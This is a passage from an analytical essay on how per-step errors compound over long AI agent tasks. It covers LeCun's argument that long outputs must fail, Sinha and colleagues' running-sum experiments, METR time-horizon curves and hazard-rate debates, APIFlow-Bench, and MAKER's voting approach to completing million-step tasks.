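The success threshold affects the horizon as much as the step accuracy does. Under the compounding rule, the 80% horizon is about 0.32 times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about 1/69 of it. A system that has a 50% chance of completing 693 steps can complete only 10 with a 99% chance of success. These ratios are the same at every step accuracy, because p cancels when one horizon is divided by another. If the rule holds, horizons at all thresholds grow at the same percentage rate.

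For a task of n steps, the accuracy required per step is the nth root of the required success rate. A task of 1,000 steps that has to succeed 99 percent of the time allows an error rate of about 1 in 100,000 per step, which is five nines of reliability. By the rule of three, demonstrating this would take about 300,000 steps without an error.

All these figures depend on what counts as a step. Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and an agent may write 100 tokens to carry out one action. In that case, an accuracy of 99.99 percent per token corresponds to about 99 percent per action. The compounding rule gives the same answer with tokens or actions, as long as p and n use the same unit.

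The number of steps also may not grow in proportion to the size of the job. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (Mannem, Mahjabin and colleagues, 2026) applies the rule to puzzles that get longer at different rates. In Block World, which involves restacking blocks, the number of moves grows roughly in line with the number of blocks. Checkers Jumping takes (N + 1)² − 1 moves at size N, and the Tower of Hanoi takes 2^N − 1 moves for N discs. A system with a step accuracy of 99.9 percent could solve towers of up to 9 discs at least half the time. At 99.99 percent, it could make about ten times as many moves at the same success rate, but the limit would rise only to 12 discs.

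A build-up of small errors does not explain why a small trained model solved the one-disc tower but none with two or more discs, although Mannem and colleagues also use the rule to explain this result. Two discs take three moves, which a model with 90 percent step accuracy would complete 73 percent of the time. A failure that early means the model was bad at individual moves.

### LeCun's argument that long outputs must fail

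The computer scientist Yann LeCun, of New York University and at the time also of Meta, used the compounding rule to argue that the current kind of language model is a dead end. These models are autoregressive, meaning they write one token at a time, each based on the text so far. LeCun made the argument in his opening statement at a debate on 24 March 2023 (NYU, *Do language models need sensory grounding for meaning and understanding?*).

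LeCun's slide, quoted in PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*, defines e as the probability that a token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. If errors are independent, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)^n, which shrinks exponentially as n grows. LeCun calls the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)" on the slide. In posts copied on the Japanese page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, he accepted that training can make e smaller but said it cannot eliminate the problem. According to Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, the chance of a fully correct answer halves about every 70 tokens if e is 1 percent, and about every 700 if it is 0.1 percent.

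LeCun's argument depends less on the assumption of independence than it appears to. Critics often attack that assumption, and *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) reports that LeCun himself called it a strong one in a 2024 interview. But the chance that several events all happen is the chance of the first, times the chance of the second given the first, and so on. If e is the chance that a token is wrong given that everything before it was right, then multiplying the values of 1 − e gives the exact probability of a correct answer, even when the tokens depend on one another.

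*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this reasoning to prove a guarantee. If each step succeeds with probability at least c whenever all the earlier ones were correct, then N steps all succeed with probability at least c^N. The same reasoning gives an upper limit of c^N if that probability never rises above some c below 1. So LeCun's conclusion follows, with or without independence, if e never drops below some fixed level above zero. The dispute should be about whether such a floor exists.

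A model that makes a slip and then fixes it has never left the set of correct answers, provided that a corrected answer counts as correct. Self-correction therefore makes e smaller than the rate of visible slips, but it doesn't necessarily bring e to zero, so the fact that models correct themselves doesn't settle the argument. Leaving the set of correct answers is also different from straying into unfamiliar text. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* objects that text unlike the training data can still be coherent and true.

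Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, attack the floor directly. They divide an answer of n tokens into k key tokens, such as factual claims and logical connectives, and n − k others that grammar and context largely determine. The chance of a correct answer is then about (1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n − k), with one error rate for each kind of token. They expect the second rate to approach zero as context builds up, which leaves only the key tokens to worry about. The outcome depends on how fast k grows:

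- If k stops growing at some maximum, the success rate eventually stops falling.
- If k grows with the logarithm of n, success falls as a power of n, much more slowly than an exponential.
- If k grows with the square root of n, success falls faster than that but still more slowly than under LeCun's formula.

The evidence from Arbuzov and colleagues does not establish any of these cases. They cite measurements in which about 9 percent of tokens depended strongly on distant context, and say their model predicts a small and stable share. If the share is stable, the number of key tokens, k, grows in proportion to the length of the answer, n, and success still falls exponentially, though about eleven times more slowly. With a 1 percent error rate on key tokens and none elsewhere, an answer of 1,000 tokens would be correct 40 percent of the time, compared with 0.004 percent under LeCun's formula.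 At 10,000 tokens it would be correct about 0.01 percent of the time. Arbuzov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet measured k and both error rates on a single benchmark, and call their model a synthesis rather than a derivation.

### Sinha and colleagues' argument that small gains buy long horizons

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the same formula to reach a much more optimistic conclusion. They ask whether it still makes economic sense to use more computation for larger models when accuracy on short tasks is barely rising. Their Proposition 1 assumes that step accuracy p is constant, steps are independent and the model never corrects itself. Under these assumptions, the task length at which the model achieves success rate s is ln(s)/ln(p), rounded up to a whole step.

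From this they calculate that when step accuracy p is close to 100 percent, a small rise in it lengthens the 50% horizon by about 0.69/(1 − p)² times the rise. An increase of 0.01 percentage points adds less than one step at 99 percent accuracy, but 77 steps at 99.9 percent.

Sinha and colleagues also calculate the step accuracy needed to keep the horizon doubling. If t is the number of doublings since the 50% horizon was one step, step accuracy p must be 2^(−1/2^t), so each doubling replaces p with its square root. The first doubling requires a rise from 50 to 70.7 percent. The next five require 84.1, 91.7, 95.8, 97.9 and 98.9 percent, which brings the horizon to 64 steps. The gain needed per doubling falls from 20.7 points to 1.1 over these six doublings, and it keeps shrinking by about half each time. Scores on short-task benchmarks would therefore rise more and more slowly while the length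 of task kept doubling. Sinha and colleagues suggest that the length of task may be a better guide to economic value, since employers often pay people for their time.

Measured in nines, however, those step gains hardly diminish. Once accuracy is high, each doubling of the horizon requires halving the error rate, which adds about 0.3 of a nine. Proposition 1 doesn't imply that halving the error rate will stay equally easy. Under the proposition, the horizon grows with step accuracy p roughly as 1/(1 − p), which the paper describes as hyperbolic, although its abstract could suggest that the relationship is exponential. The horizon grows exponentially over time only if the error rate halves at regular intervals.

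Sinha and colleagues connect the result to measurements by METR, a research organisation that tests AI capabilities. METR found that the length of software tasks that leading models complete with a 50% success rate was doubling every seven months. It measures length by how long a person would take, so the comparison also depends on the number of steps growing in proportion to that time.

LeCun's and Sinha's conclusions are mathematically compatible. LeCun keeps the error rate fixed and lets the answer get longer, so the probability of success approaches zero. Sinha and colleagues instead calculate how long a task can be at a fixed success threshold, and that length grows without limit as the error rate approaches zero. Real tasks have a finite length, so a nonzero error rate may be low enough. A model that makes one unrecoverable error per ten million tokens would eventually fail if it kept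 generating, but it would produce a correct answer of 100,000 tokens 99 percent of the time. Which conclusion matters more in practice depends on how far the error rate can fall and at what cost, and neither can be calculated from the formula.

### Uneven steps and recoverable errors

Miranda lists the formula's three assumptions: the error rate is the same at every position, errors are independent, and no error can be undone. If one of these assumptions fails, the success rate can be higher or lower than the formula gives, depending on how it fails.

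When some steps are harder than others, the chance of completing the task is the product of the individual step accuracies instead of p^n. For a given average accuracy, this chance is lower when accuracy varies between steps. A task with 49 steps that never fail and one that fails half the time has an average step accuracy of 99 percent. It succeeds 50 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent if every step had 99 percent accuracy. Accuracy can also decline during a run, as Sinha and colleagues observed in their experiments. An evaluator who measures p only on the first steps will then overestimate success on the whole task.

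An agent that can recover from errors can complete longer tasks. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) models a run as moving between three states, in effect sound, contaminated by an error, and beyond repair. At each step, a sound run becomes contaminated with probability q. A contaminated run returns to the sound state with probability r or becomes irreparable with probability b. If errors are rare, the share that become irreparable is about b/(r + b), so the run behaves as if its error rate per step were q × b/(r + b). With q at 1 percent and r nine times as large as b, the agent repairs 90 percent of its errors and the 50% horizon rises from 69 steps to roughly 700, about the same increase as an extra nine of step accuracy would give.

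Success still declines exponentially in that model, only more slowly. Miranda proposes a two-state version in which a run that has gone wrong can always recover, so the probability of being on track settles at a fixed level instead of falling to zero. If a sound run has a 1 percent chance of going wrong at each step, and each later step has a 20 percent chance of bringing it back, that level is about 95 percent, however long the run lasts. The two models differ mainly in whether some errors are irreparable, such as a payment sent to the wrong account. Recovery also helps only if the task allows it, and a benchmark that fails any run containing a wrong step does not.

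### Why correlated errors raise the chance of a clean run

Errors are positively correlated when a failure on one step makes failures on others more likely. If each step's overall error rate stays the same, this correlation raises the chance of a run with no errors, because the same number of errors is concentrated in fewer runs.

If two steps each fail 10 percent of the time and their failures are independent, both steps succeed 81 percent of the time. This rises to 90 percent if the steps always fail together and falls to 80 percent if they never do. The range is much wider for a long task. With 50 steps at 99 percent accuracy, the chance of finishing without an error is 61 percent if failures are independent, but it can range from 50 percent, when no run has more than one error, to 99 percent, when all the steps fail together. In general, the chance that n steps with accuracy p all succeed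 is p^n if failures are independent and p if all the steps succeed or fail together.

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) gives an example of the opposite extreme. One coin flip decides two steps, and the first succeeds on heads and the second on tails. Each step succeeds half the time, so multiplying their success rates gives a quarter, but the chance that both succeed is zero. If both succeeded on heads, that chance would be a half.

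With more than two steps, positive correlation between every pair of steps does not guarantee that the chance of completing the whole task is at least p^n. A sufficient condition is that each step is at least as likely to succeed after an unbroken series of successes as it is on average.

Differences between runs can produce this kind of correlation. Suppose a system works perfectly in half its sessions and has a step accuracy of 98 percent in the other half. Its average step accuracy is 99 percent, so the compounding rule predicts that it will complete 61 percent of 50-step tasks and 0.7 percent of 500-step tasks. It actually completes 68 percent of the 50-step tasks and 50 percent of the 500-step tasks. As *Grounded Scaling* (2026) correctly states, the success rate on longer and longer tasks approaches the share of sessions in which no step can fail.

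If no session is perfect, the probability of success falls to zero as the task gets longer, but it need not fall exponentially, contrary to the paper's claim. For example, if step accuracy differs from session to session and is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 100 percent, a task of n steps succeeds with probability 1/(n + 1). For 100 steps this is about 1 percent, whereas raising the average accuracy of 50 percent to the power of 100 gives practically zero.

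Khanal and colleagues note that a confused agent tends to stay confused, and they expect this to make reliability fall faster as tasks get longer. In an appendix, they argue that positive correlation between errors lowers the chance of a clean run, which is the reverse of the correct result. They use the inclusion–exclusion formula for the probability of no error, which starts from 1 and subtracts the error probability of every step. That counts a run with errors on two steps twice, so the formula then adds back the probability that each pair of steps fails together, before smaller corrections for larger groups. Khanal and colleagues subtract the pair term instead of adding it. As a result, when all steps fail together, their upper limit on success is below the true value, p, the success rate of a single step.

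Their claim that correlation also makes outcomes more variable is false in the same extreme case. The outcome of a task that succeeds with probability q has variance q(1 − q). For 20 steps at 99 percent accuracy, this is 0.15 if errors are independent, but 0.01 if all the steps fail together.

If the chance of a first error stays the same, any further errors it causes don't change the chance of a run with no errors, because the run has already gone wrong. They do lower the average step accuracy and make recovery harder. An agent whose errors lead to more errors is therefore worse than one whose errors don't, but the two agents differ in their average error rate as well as in how correlated their errors are.

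It therefore matters whether an evaluator measures step accuracy over all steps or only over those with no errors before them. Sinha and colleagues count every step, whether or not the model's previous state was correct. In software tasks, *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) found that agents got 3.0 percent of steps wrong after a correct step and 40.4 percent after a wrong one. If those rates held throughout a long run, about 4.8 percent of all steps would be wrong. Raising the average accuracy of 95.2 percent to the power of 50 predicts that 9 percent of 50-step runs will have no errors. The correct figure is 22 percent, which comes from using the 97 percent accuracy after correct steps instead. Agents in *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) also did better than multiplication predicted, completing 74 percent of 20-part chains rather than 41 percent, though the way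 the benchmark grades chains probably accounts for some of the difference.

"Correlated errors" can also refer to repeated attempts at a single step. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that takes several votes on each step, and uses the term for steps on which the votes tend to be wrong together. This kind of correlation does lower the success rate, because voting cannot correct a mistake that most of the voters share.

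## Checking the calculation against how AI agents fail

The compounding rule predicts how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and researchers have tested this prediction on real systems. The cleanest test uses a simple task of adjustable length and records whether each step is right. Results from realistic work are harder to interpret because longer tasks usually differ in other ways too, and graders often don't check every step. The results differ from p^n in both directions. Some systems fail sooner than expected from their accuracy on the first step, while others complete long tasks more often than expected from their success on short ones.

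### A running sum

Sinha and colleagues designed a task that requires no planning and no outside knowledge. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On every turn the model received one or more words, looked up their numbers, added them to a running total and reported the result. Since the model was given the plan in the words and the knowledge in the dictionary, it could fail only by carrying out the instructions badly.

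The paper's first experiment compared seven open models from two families, Qwen3 (4 to 32 billion parameters) and Gemma3 (4 to 27 billion). The models received one word per turn and had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All except the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn, but by turn 15 even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs. A model with a constant accuracy of 99 percent would not have reached that point until turn 69. A 50% horizon of 15 turns corresponds to a constant accuracy of about 95.5 percent. An evaluator who tested only the first turn and then applied the compounding rule would have greatly overestimated the horizon.

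Larger models lasted many more turns than smaller ones in the same family, although most of them scored nearly the same on the first turn. This supports the researchers' argument that single-step tests can hide large differences in the length of task models can manage.

Accuracy also fell as the runs went on. A wrong total didn't automatically make later turns count as wrong, because Sinha and colleagues marked each turn on whether the model correctly added the new number to the total it had last reported. They considered whether accuracy fell because the conversation was getting longer or because seeing its own mistakes made a model more likely to make others.

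To separate the effect of length from the effect of earlier errors, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones, varied the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy on turn 100. Even when all the earlier answers were right, accuracy was lower than on the first turn, so length alone reduced it. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose, an effect they call self-conditioning. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect on turn 100 after an error-free history, but errors in the history lowered their accuracy too. The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models that reasoned at length before answering, even when every earlier answer was wrong, possibly because their written reasoning didn't refer back to those answers.

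However, self-conditioning cannot explain why Qwen3-32B lasted fewer than 15 turns, because a run failed at the model's first mistake, before it had any mistakes of its own to imitate. Self-conditioning matters in tasks where an agent can still recover from a mistake.

In a second experiment, Sinha and colleagues gave each model all the words in a single turn and searched for the most words it could add up correctly at least 80 percent of the time. Even the largest models failed beyond six words without written reasoning. The leading models of 2025 did far better when they reasoned in writing, though their results varied widely.

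| Model | Steps at 80% success | Error rate per step implied by the compounding rule |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

The last column is a conversion that assumes errors were equally likely at every step. Even so, it shows that a short test would reveal little. On 200 single additions, all four models would probably make at most one mistake each.

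Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that success on their task is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work. Because a model could in theory learn to add a list of numbers all at once instead of step by step, they repeated the second experiment with a chain of matrix multiplications, which is harder to do in parallel. The models could not multiply even two matrices without written reasoning, but they managed much longer chains with it.

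### Where errors enter real runs

Real agents make mistakes that resemble self-conditioning, but the exact frequency is unknown. Sinha and colleagues read published descriptions of failed runs on three agent benchmarks, looking for agents that repeated or built on their earlier mistakes. They estimate that this happened in roughly 20 percent of failures on GAIA, 33 percent on WebShop, a simulated online shop, and 48 percent on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks. They caution that deciding whether a step was correct on such tasks is partly a matter of judgement.

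*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* examined 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. The researchers had the AI model Claude read each run in full and mark the earliest fault that led to the failure. The median position of this fault was 18 percent of the way through the run. In 72 percent of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88 percent of those cases no agent acted on it. Some part of the system flagged a problem in 31 percent of runs, but no response removed the error.

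The sample contains only failed runs, which helps explain why these figures make recovery look almost impossible. An agent that noticed and repaired its mistake would probably have completed the task, and its run would not have been in the study. The figures therefore can't be used to estimate the recovery rate that a more realistic version of the compounding rule would need.

The median fault came 18 percent of the way through a run. If each step carried the same risk of a fatal error, the median would be that early only for agents that failed about 98 percent of the time. Unless these agents failed that often, the beginning of a run was riskier than the rest. This could be because agents make their most important decisions early, or because some tasks were so hard for them that they went wrong almost immediately.

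### Chains of up to 20 subtasks

*APIFlow-Bench*, from the software company Postman, tests the compounding rule on work like that which companies want agents to do. Each task is a support ticket about an API, an interface through which programs exchange data. In one, a nightly data transfer has failed because its access token has expired. The agent has to renew the token, fetch the current reading and report it with its reference number. The benchmark has 241 standalone subtasks and 226 chains of up to 20 subtasks, set in 13 simulated environments. Postman ran 19 models five times on each subtask and chain.

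The models passed 92.9 percent of the single subtasks and 74.4 percent of the 20-subtask chains. If failures were independent, the chains' pass rate would have been 41.4 percent, which the researchers calculated by multiplying the pass rates of the 20 subtasks separately for each model and environment. Differences between strong and weak models can't explain the gap between the predicted and actual rates, because each model's prediction came from its own results. For chains of two subtasks, the predicted and actual rates were both about 84 percent, but this was partly luck, because large differences in individual environments cancelled out.

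The gap does not show that the agents were much more reliable than the rule implies, because single subtasks and chains are graded differently. Each single subtask gets its own grade, but a chain's grade depends only on the last subtask and the earlier results that later work needs. Agents can skip the rest, and successful runs on the 20-subtask chains made a median of 14 calls, fewer than one per subtask. Each single subtask also requires its own final report, so multiplying the pass rates counts twenty chances of a mistake in the report, while a chain has only one.

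Selective grading might explain the whole gap. The predicted 41.4 percent corresponds to an average success rate of 95.7 percent across 20 subtasks. If the grade depended on only seven of them, the compounding rule would give about 73 percent, almost exactly what the models achieved.

The researchers suggest a second cause: a model that handles the early parts of an environment well tends to handle the later parts well too. The distribution of failures also shows that a chain was not a series of 20 equal risks. The 74.4 percent is an average over nine environments. In two of them, the models completed only 4.2 and 17.9 percent of the chains, usually because they did the work correctly and then submitted a final report that the grader rejected. The paper's counts imply a success rate of about 92 percent in the other seven. So most failures on the longest chains came from two particular reports,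 and adding one more environment like these would have lowered the benchmark's average by about six points.

The average also leaves out two environments in which no model ever completed a 20-subtask chain. Including them lowers the success rate to 60.9 percent. A reference solution shows that these chains can be completed, but their instructions omit some of the intermediate steps that the grader checks. *APIFlow-Bench* is good evidence against multiplying subtask scores to predict a chain's score, but its small number of environments and selective grading make it weak evidence about how errors build up within a run.

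### METR's time horizons and Ord's half-life

Much of the debate about long tasks relies on data from METR, which measures a task's length by how long it takes a person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the organisation pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A task's length is normally the geometric mean of their successful completion times, though METR uses estimates for some tasks. METR then runs each AI agent on every task, usually six times.

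METR fits the results with a curve that gives the success rate on a task of length t as 1/(1 + (t/h)^β), which is a logistic curve when plotted against the logarithm of task length. The parameter h is the 50% time horizon, and β determines how steeply success falls around it. METR also uses the curve to find the task length at which the success rate is 80%. A two-hour time horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, and agents usually finish them several times faster. A set of 1,000 separate one-hour problems doesn't count as a 1,000-hour task, because different people or agents could solve them in parallel.

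The Oxford researcher Toby Ord (2025) proposed a simpler curve in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* He assumed a constant hazard rate, meaning that an agent that has not yet failed has the same chance of failing in each further minute of the task, measured in human working time. The success rate on a task that takes a human t minutes is then 2^(−t/h), where h is the 50% time horizon and acts as a half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, just as doubling the number of steps does under the compounding rule.

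Ord argued that his constant-hazard curve fitted METR's data roughly as well as the logistic curve, with one fewer number to adjust. Like the compounding rule, the constant-hazard curve puts the 80% horizon at 0.32 times the 50% horizon. METR's estimates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. The curve fitted human results less well. People succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant hazard implies about 6 percent success at 12 hours, but METR's figure was above 20 percent. Ord offered the constant hazard as a starting assumption that better evidence might overturn.

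In January 2026 Gus Hamilton reanalysed the data with a Weibull curve, 2^(−(t/h)^κ), which allows the hazard to change. The hazard is constant if κ is 1, declines as the task goes on if κ is below 1, and rises if κ is above 1. Ord reports in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that Hamilton's estimates of κ were significantly below 1 for every AI model, with most around 0.6, compared with 0.37 for humans.

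That persuaded Ord to drop his assumption of a constant hazard, and in February 2026 he concluded that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on. If so, his earlier model underestimated agents' success on tasks longer than their 50% horizon and overestimated it on shorter ones. He also noted that κ had changed little from one AI model to the next, so progress had come from a lower hazard at every length.

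### How a mix of tasks imitates a declining hazard

A declining hazard curve does not show that agents become less likely to fail as they work through a task. The curve compares different tasks, since METR's two-hour tasks are not the first halves of its four-hour tasks. If agents fail at a higher hourly rate on some tasks than on others, the hazard can appear to decline even though it is constant within every task.

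Suppose that half the tasks of any length are easy, with a 5 percent chance of failure for each hour the task would take a human, and half are hard, with a 50 percent chance. An analyst who knows only the overall success rates would see the following.

| Task length | Overall success rate | Apparent chance of failing in the final hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 72.5% | 27.5% |
| 2 hours | 57.6% | 20.5% |
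| 5 hours | 40.3% | 8.2% |
| 9 hours | 31.6% | 5.3% |

The apparent hazard falls by four fifths, even though no task becomes less risky as the agent proceeds. Hard tasks contribute a third of the successes at one hour but almost none at nine hours, so the apparent hazard is then close to 5 percent. Statisticians have known this effect for decades, and *A stochastic evolutionary model generating a mixture of exponential distributions* (2015) cites proofs that the combined failure rate of two groups with constant rates always declines.

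Ord had warned in a footnote to his 2025 paper that a constant hazard might hold for every task without being visible in the total. Hamilton's result does not rule this out, so Ord's change of view was justified for the curve as a whole, but not for what happens during a single task.

METR's tasks differ greatly in difficulty, even when they take people about the same time. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If its chance of success were 50 percent on each task, six runs of the same task would all end the same way only 3 percent of the time.

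Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that success curves alone cannot settle the question. A set of tasks that each have a constant hazard can produce any logistic curve with β of 1 or less, and any Weibull curve with κ of 1 or less. When Zhao simulated tasks with constant but unequal hazards and fitted a Weibull curve to the results, κ was 0.53, lower than the typical value for AI models in Hamilton's analysis.

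Repeated runs of the same task can also help test whether the hazard is constant. If it is, attempting a task twice carries the same risk of failure as a single attempt at a task twice as long with the same hazard. The chance of succeeding both times should then equal the success rate on tasks twice as long, provided the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length. If the hazard instead fell as a task went on, doubling the length would lower the success rate less than requiring a second success would, and the two rates would match only at more than twice the length.

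Zhao applied this test to METR's published records of individual runs. For the median leading model in the newer records, the match came at about 1.4 times the length, which suggests that the hazard rises during a task. None of Zhao's main analyses found a statistically clear decline in hazard for any model. The evidence for a rise is less secure. The rise was statistically clear for all five leading models in the older records, even when Zhao compared only runs launched at different times. In the newer records, it was clear for nine of ten leading models in the main analysis, but for none when Zhao kept only tasks that people had been timed on.

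A rise in the measured risk of failure per minute could also have other causes. Long tasks may be harder for an agent than their human working time suggests, in which case the risk per minute would be higher on longer tasks without increasing during any of them. The method can also show a rising hazard where there is none if runs of the same task tend to fail together for a shared reason, such as a fault in the test computers. Zhao concludes that researchers would need to run agents repeatedly on the same task cut to several lengths, which METR's data don't provide.

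### Estimating a 99% time horizon

The choice of curve matters most at high success rates, where there is little data to check it against. METR doesn't publish 99% time horizons, but each curve implies one. With a constant hazard, the 99% horizon is again about 1/69 (0.0145) of the 50% horizon. This ratio is 0.0145^(1/κ) with a Weibull curve and (1/99)^(1/β) with a logistic curve.

The table applies these formulas to GPT-5, for which METR estimated a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. The β of 1.11 is Zhao's estimate from METR's older records. The κ values of 0.6 and 0.9 are the ends of the range for leading models that Zhao quotes from Hamilton's analysis.

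| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | 99.9% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 44 minutes | 2.0 minutes | 12 seconds |
| Logistic, β = 1.11 | 39 minutes | 2.2 minutes | 16 seconds |
| Weibull, κ = 0.9 | 39 minutes | 1.2 minutes | 6 seconds |
| Weibull, κ = 0.6 | 21 minutes | 7 seconds | 0.15 seconds |

Ord reports that the 99% horizon on the Weibull curve is 1/20 of the horizon on the logistic curve. The table gives a similar ratio, about 1/18, when κ is 0.6, but a little over 1/2 when κ is 0.9. At 99.9%, the ratio is about 1/110 when κ is 0.6 and about 1/3 when κ is 0.9. The ratio therefore depends on κ as well as on the success rate.

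With κ at 0.6, the Weibull curve disagrees with the logistic one at 80 percent, where METR has enough data to test it. It also implies a 99.9 percent horizon of 0.15 seconds, which is too short for any human task, so in practice the agent can't reach three nines on any task. The comparison with κ at 0.9 is more troubling for forecasters, because the two curves agree almost exactly at 50 and 80 percent but differ by nearly a factor of two at 99 percent and three at 99.9 percent.

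METR doesn't have enough data to distinguish between two such curves. On tasks that take a person 2.2 minutes, the logistic curve predicts that GPT-5 fails 1.0 percent of the time, and the Weibull curve with κ at 0.9 predicts 1.7 percent. An evaluator would need roughly 2,000 independent trials for an 80 percent chance of detecting this difference at the usual significance level. The newer set of METR records has only 228 tasks of all lengths, and six runs of one task are not six independent trials. Broken tasks would also obscure the difference. If 1 percent of the short tasks were impossible to pass, an agent that otherwise followed the logistic curve would fail about 2 percent of the short tasks, more than either curve predicts.

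METR gives similar reasons for not publishing a 99% horizon. Estimating one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and it is hard to measure reliably how long people take to complete such tasks. Hamilton found that the logistic curve fitted the existing data slightly better, while Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because he considers it more plausible before seeing the data. Ord's broader conclusion that 99% horizons are deeply uncertain is better supported than his preference for the Weibull.

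The growth rate of the 99% horizon is less uncertain than its length. If κ or β stays the same from one model to the next, horizons at every success rate grow by the same percentage. METR expects this to be roughly true because its 50% and 80% horizons have followed very similar trends.

### Do only a few tokens matter?

The key-token proposal by Arbuzov and colleagues would also explain why success declines slowly, if the number of important tokens grows more slowly than the length of the answer. None of the experiments above tests this directly. The running sum offers little support because every number affects the total, so the number of important steps grows in proportion to length. A success curve from METR can't test it either, because a mix of easy and hard tasks would produce the same shape.

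The evidence that Arbuzov and colleagues cite shows that some tokens matter more than others. In one study, models that were better at predicting the 9 percent of tokens that depended most on distant text also tended to perform better on other tasks (the correlation between prediction error and performance was about −0.96). How well they predicted the other 91 percent had almost no correlation with performance. This is a good reason to test models on the important tokens, but it doesn't show that the number of important tokens grows slowly.

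The proposal by Arbuzov and colleagues remains a hypothesis. Their main evidence is a method that shrinks the text a model has to keep in memory by 99 percent while losing less than 1.5 percent of accuracy. They argue that this would be impossible unless the number of important tokens eventually stopped growing. That doesn't follow, because 1 percent of a text still grows in proportion to the text. The method also shows how much a model needs to remember of what it has read, not how many decisions it has to get right while writing.

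### When the compounding rule is a reasonable first estimate

The compounding rule works best for repetitive jobs in which every item has to be right and no later step corrects mistakes. Suppose an agent copies figures from 200 similar invoices into a report, and one wrong figure spoils it. If the agent is 99.9 percent accurate on each invoice, the rule gives an 82 percent chance of a correct report.

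Even then, the evaluator should measure accuracy throughout the job, not only on the first few invoices, and count only steps with no errors before them.

When tasks differ in difficulty, the rule predicts too few successes on long tasks, and the error grows as the prediction extends further beyond the lengths tested. In the earlier example of easy and hard tasks, the success rate was 72.5 percent at one hour. Squaring this gives 53 percent for two-hour tasks, fairly close to the true 58 percent. Raising it to the ninth power gives 5.5 percent for nine-hour tasks, but the true figure is 32 percent. The rule may therefore be useful for tasks two or three times as long as those tested, but it may be badly wrong for tasks ten times as long. Grouping the tasks by difficulty and applying the rule to each group separately removes much of this error.

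An error rate from one kind of work should not be applied to another, because an extra hour of human working time seems to add much more difficulty in some fields than in others. Khanal and colleagues tested agents on tasks that take people from under five minutes to over two hours, and gave partial credit for each part completed. Between the shortest and longest tasks, the average score fell from 0.90 to 0.44 in software engineering, but from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing.

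The rule is least useful for converting a 50% horizon into the length of task an agent can complete 99% of the time. For GPT-5, plausible curves put that length between seven seconds and about two minutes. Anyone who needs 99% reliability should test the agent on several hundred of the tasks they want done.

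## Lowering failure rates with repeated runs, voting and checks

A system can be much more reliable than the model inside it. In 1956 the mathematician John von Neumann showed that a machine made of unreliable parts can be as reliable as its designer wants, as long as the parts fail rarely enough and independently. His design carried many copies of each signal in parallel and repeatedly took majority votes among them, which removed errors before they could build up.

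Data centres rely on a simpler kind of redundancy. In *Exponential Value at Linear Cost*, Marc Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, considers N servers that can each do all the work alone and are each available a fraction A of the time. At least one is available 1 − (1 − A)^N of the time, so three servers with two nines each provide six nines. But if all three are in one building that has power only 99.99 percent of the time, the group can't exceed four nines, however many servers the owner adds.

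The formula for servers also gives pass@k, which is useful only when someone can recognise a correct answer. Otherwise, the system can choose among several answers by vote.

### A million moves without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, published in November 2025, describes MAKER, a system from Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin that uses voting. MAKER solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. Leading models working alone could manage five or six discs before their success rate dropped to zero.

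MAKER splits the puzzle into single moves and makes a fresh call to the model for each one. The prompt contains the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the discs. The model outputs the next move and the resulting position, which go into the next prompt. Since the prompt leaves out the rest of the run, it doesn't get longer and contains no record of earlier mistakes. As the number of discs grew, the model's error rate per move stayed about the same. Similarly, in Sinha and colleagues' running-sum task, models stayed accurate for longer when the prompt included only the most recent turns.

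In the second part of the method, MAKER discards any reply that is longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, and asks again. Length is a useful warning sign because a model whose reasoning has gone wrong tends to repeat itself. Roughly 10 percent of replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong, compared with roughly 0.1 percent of shorter ones.

Each remaining reply counts as one vote, and MAKER accepts the first answer that leads every other answer by k votes. Two replies vote for the same answer only if they give the same move and the same resulting position.

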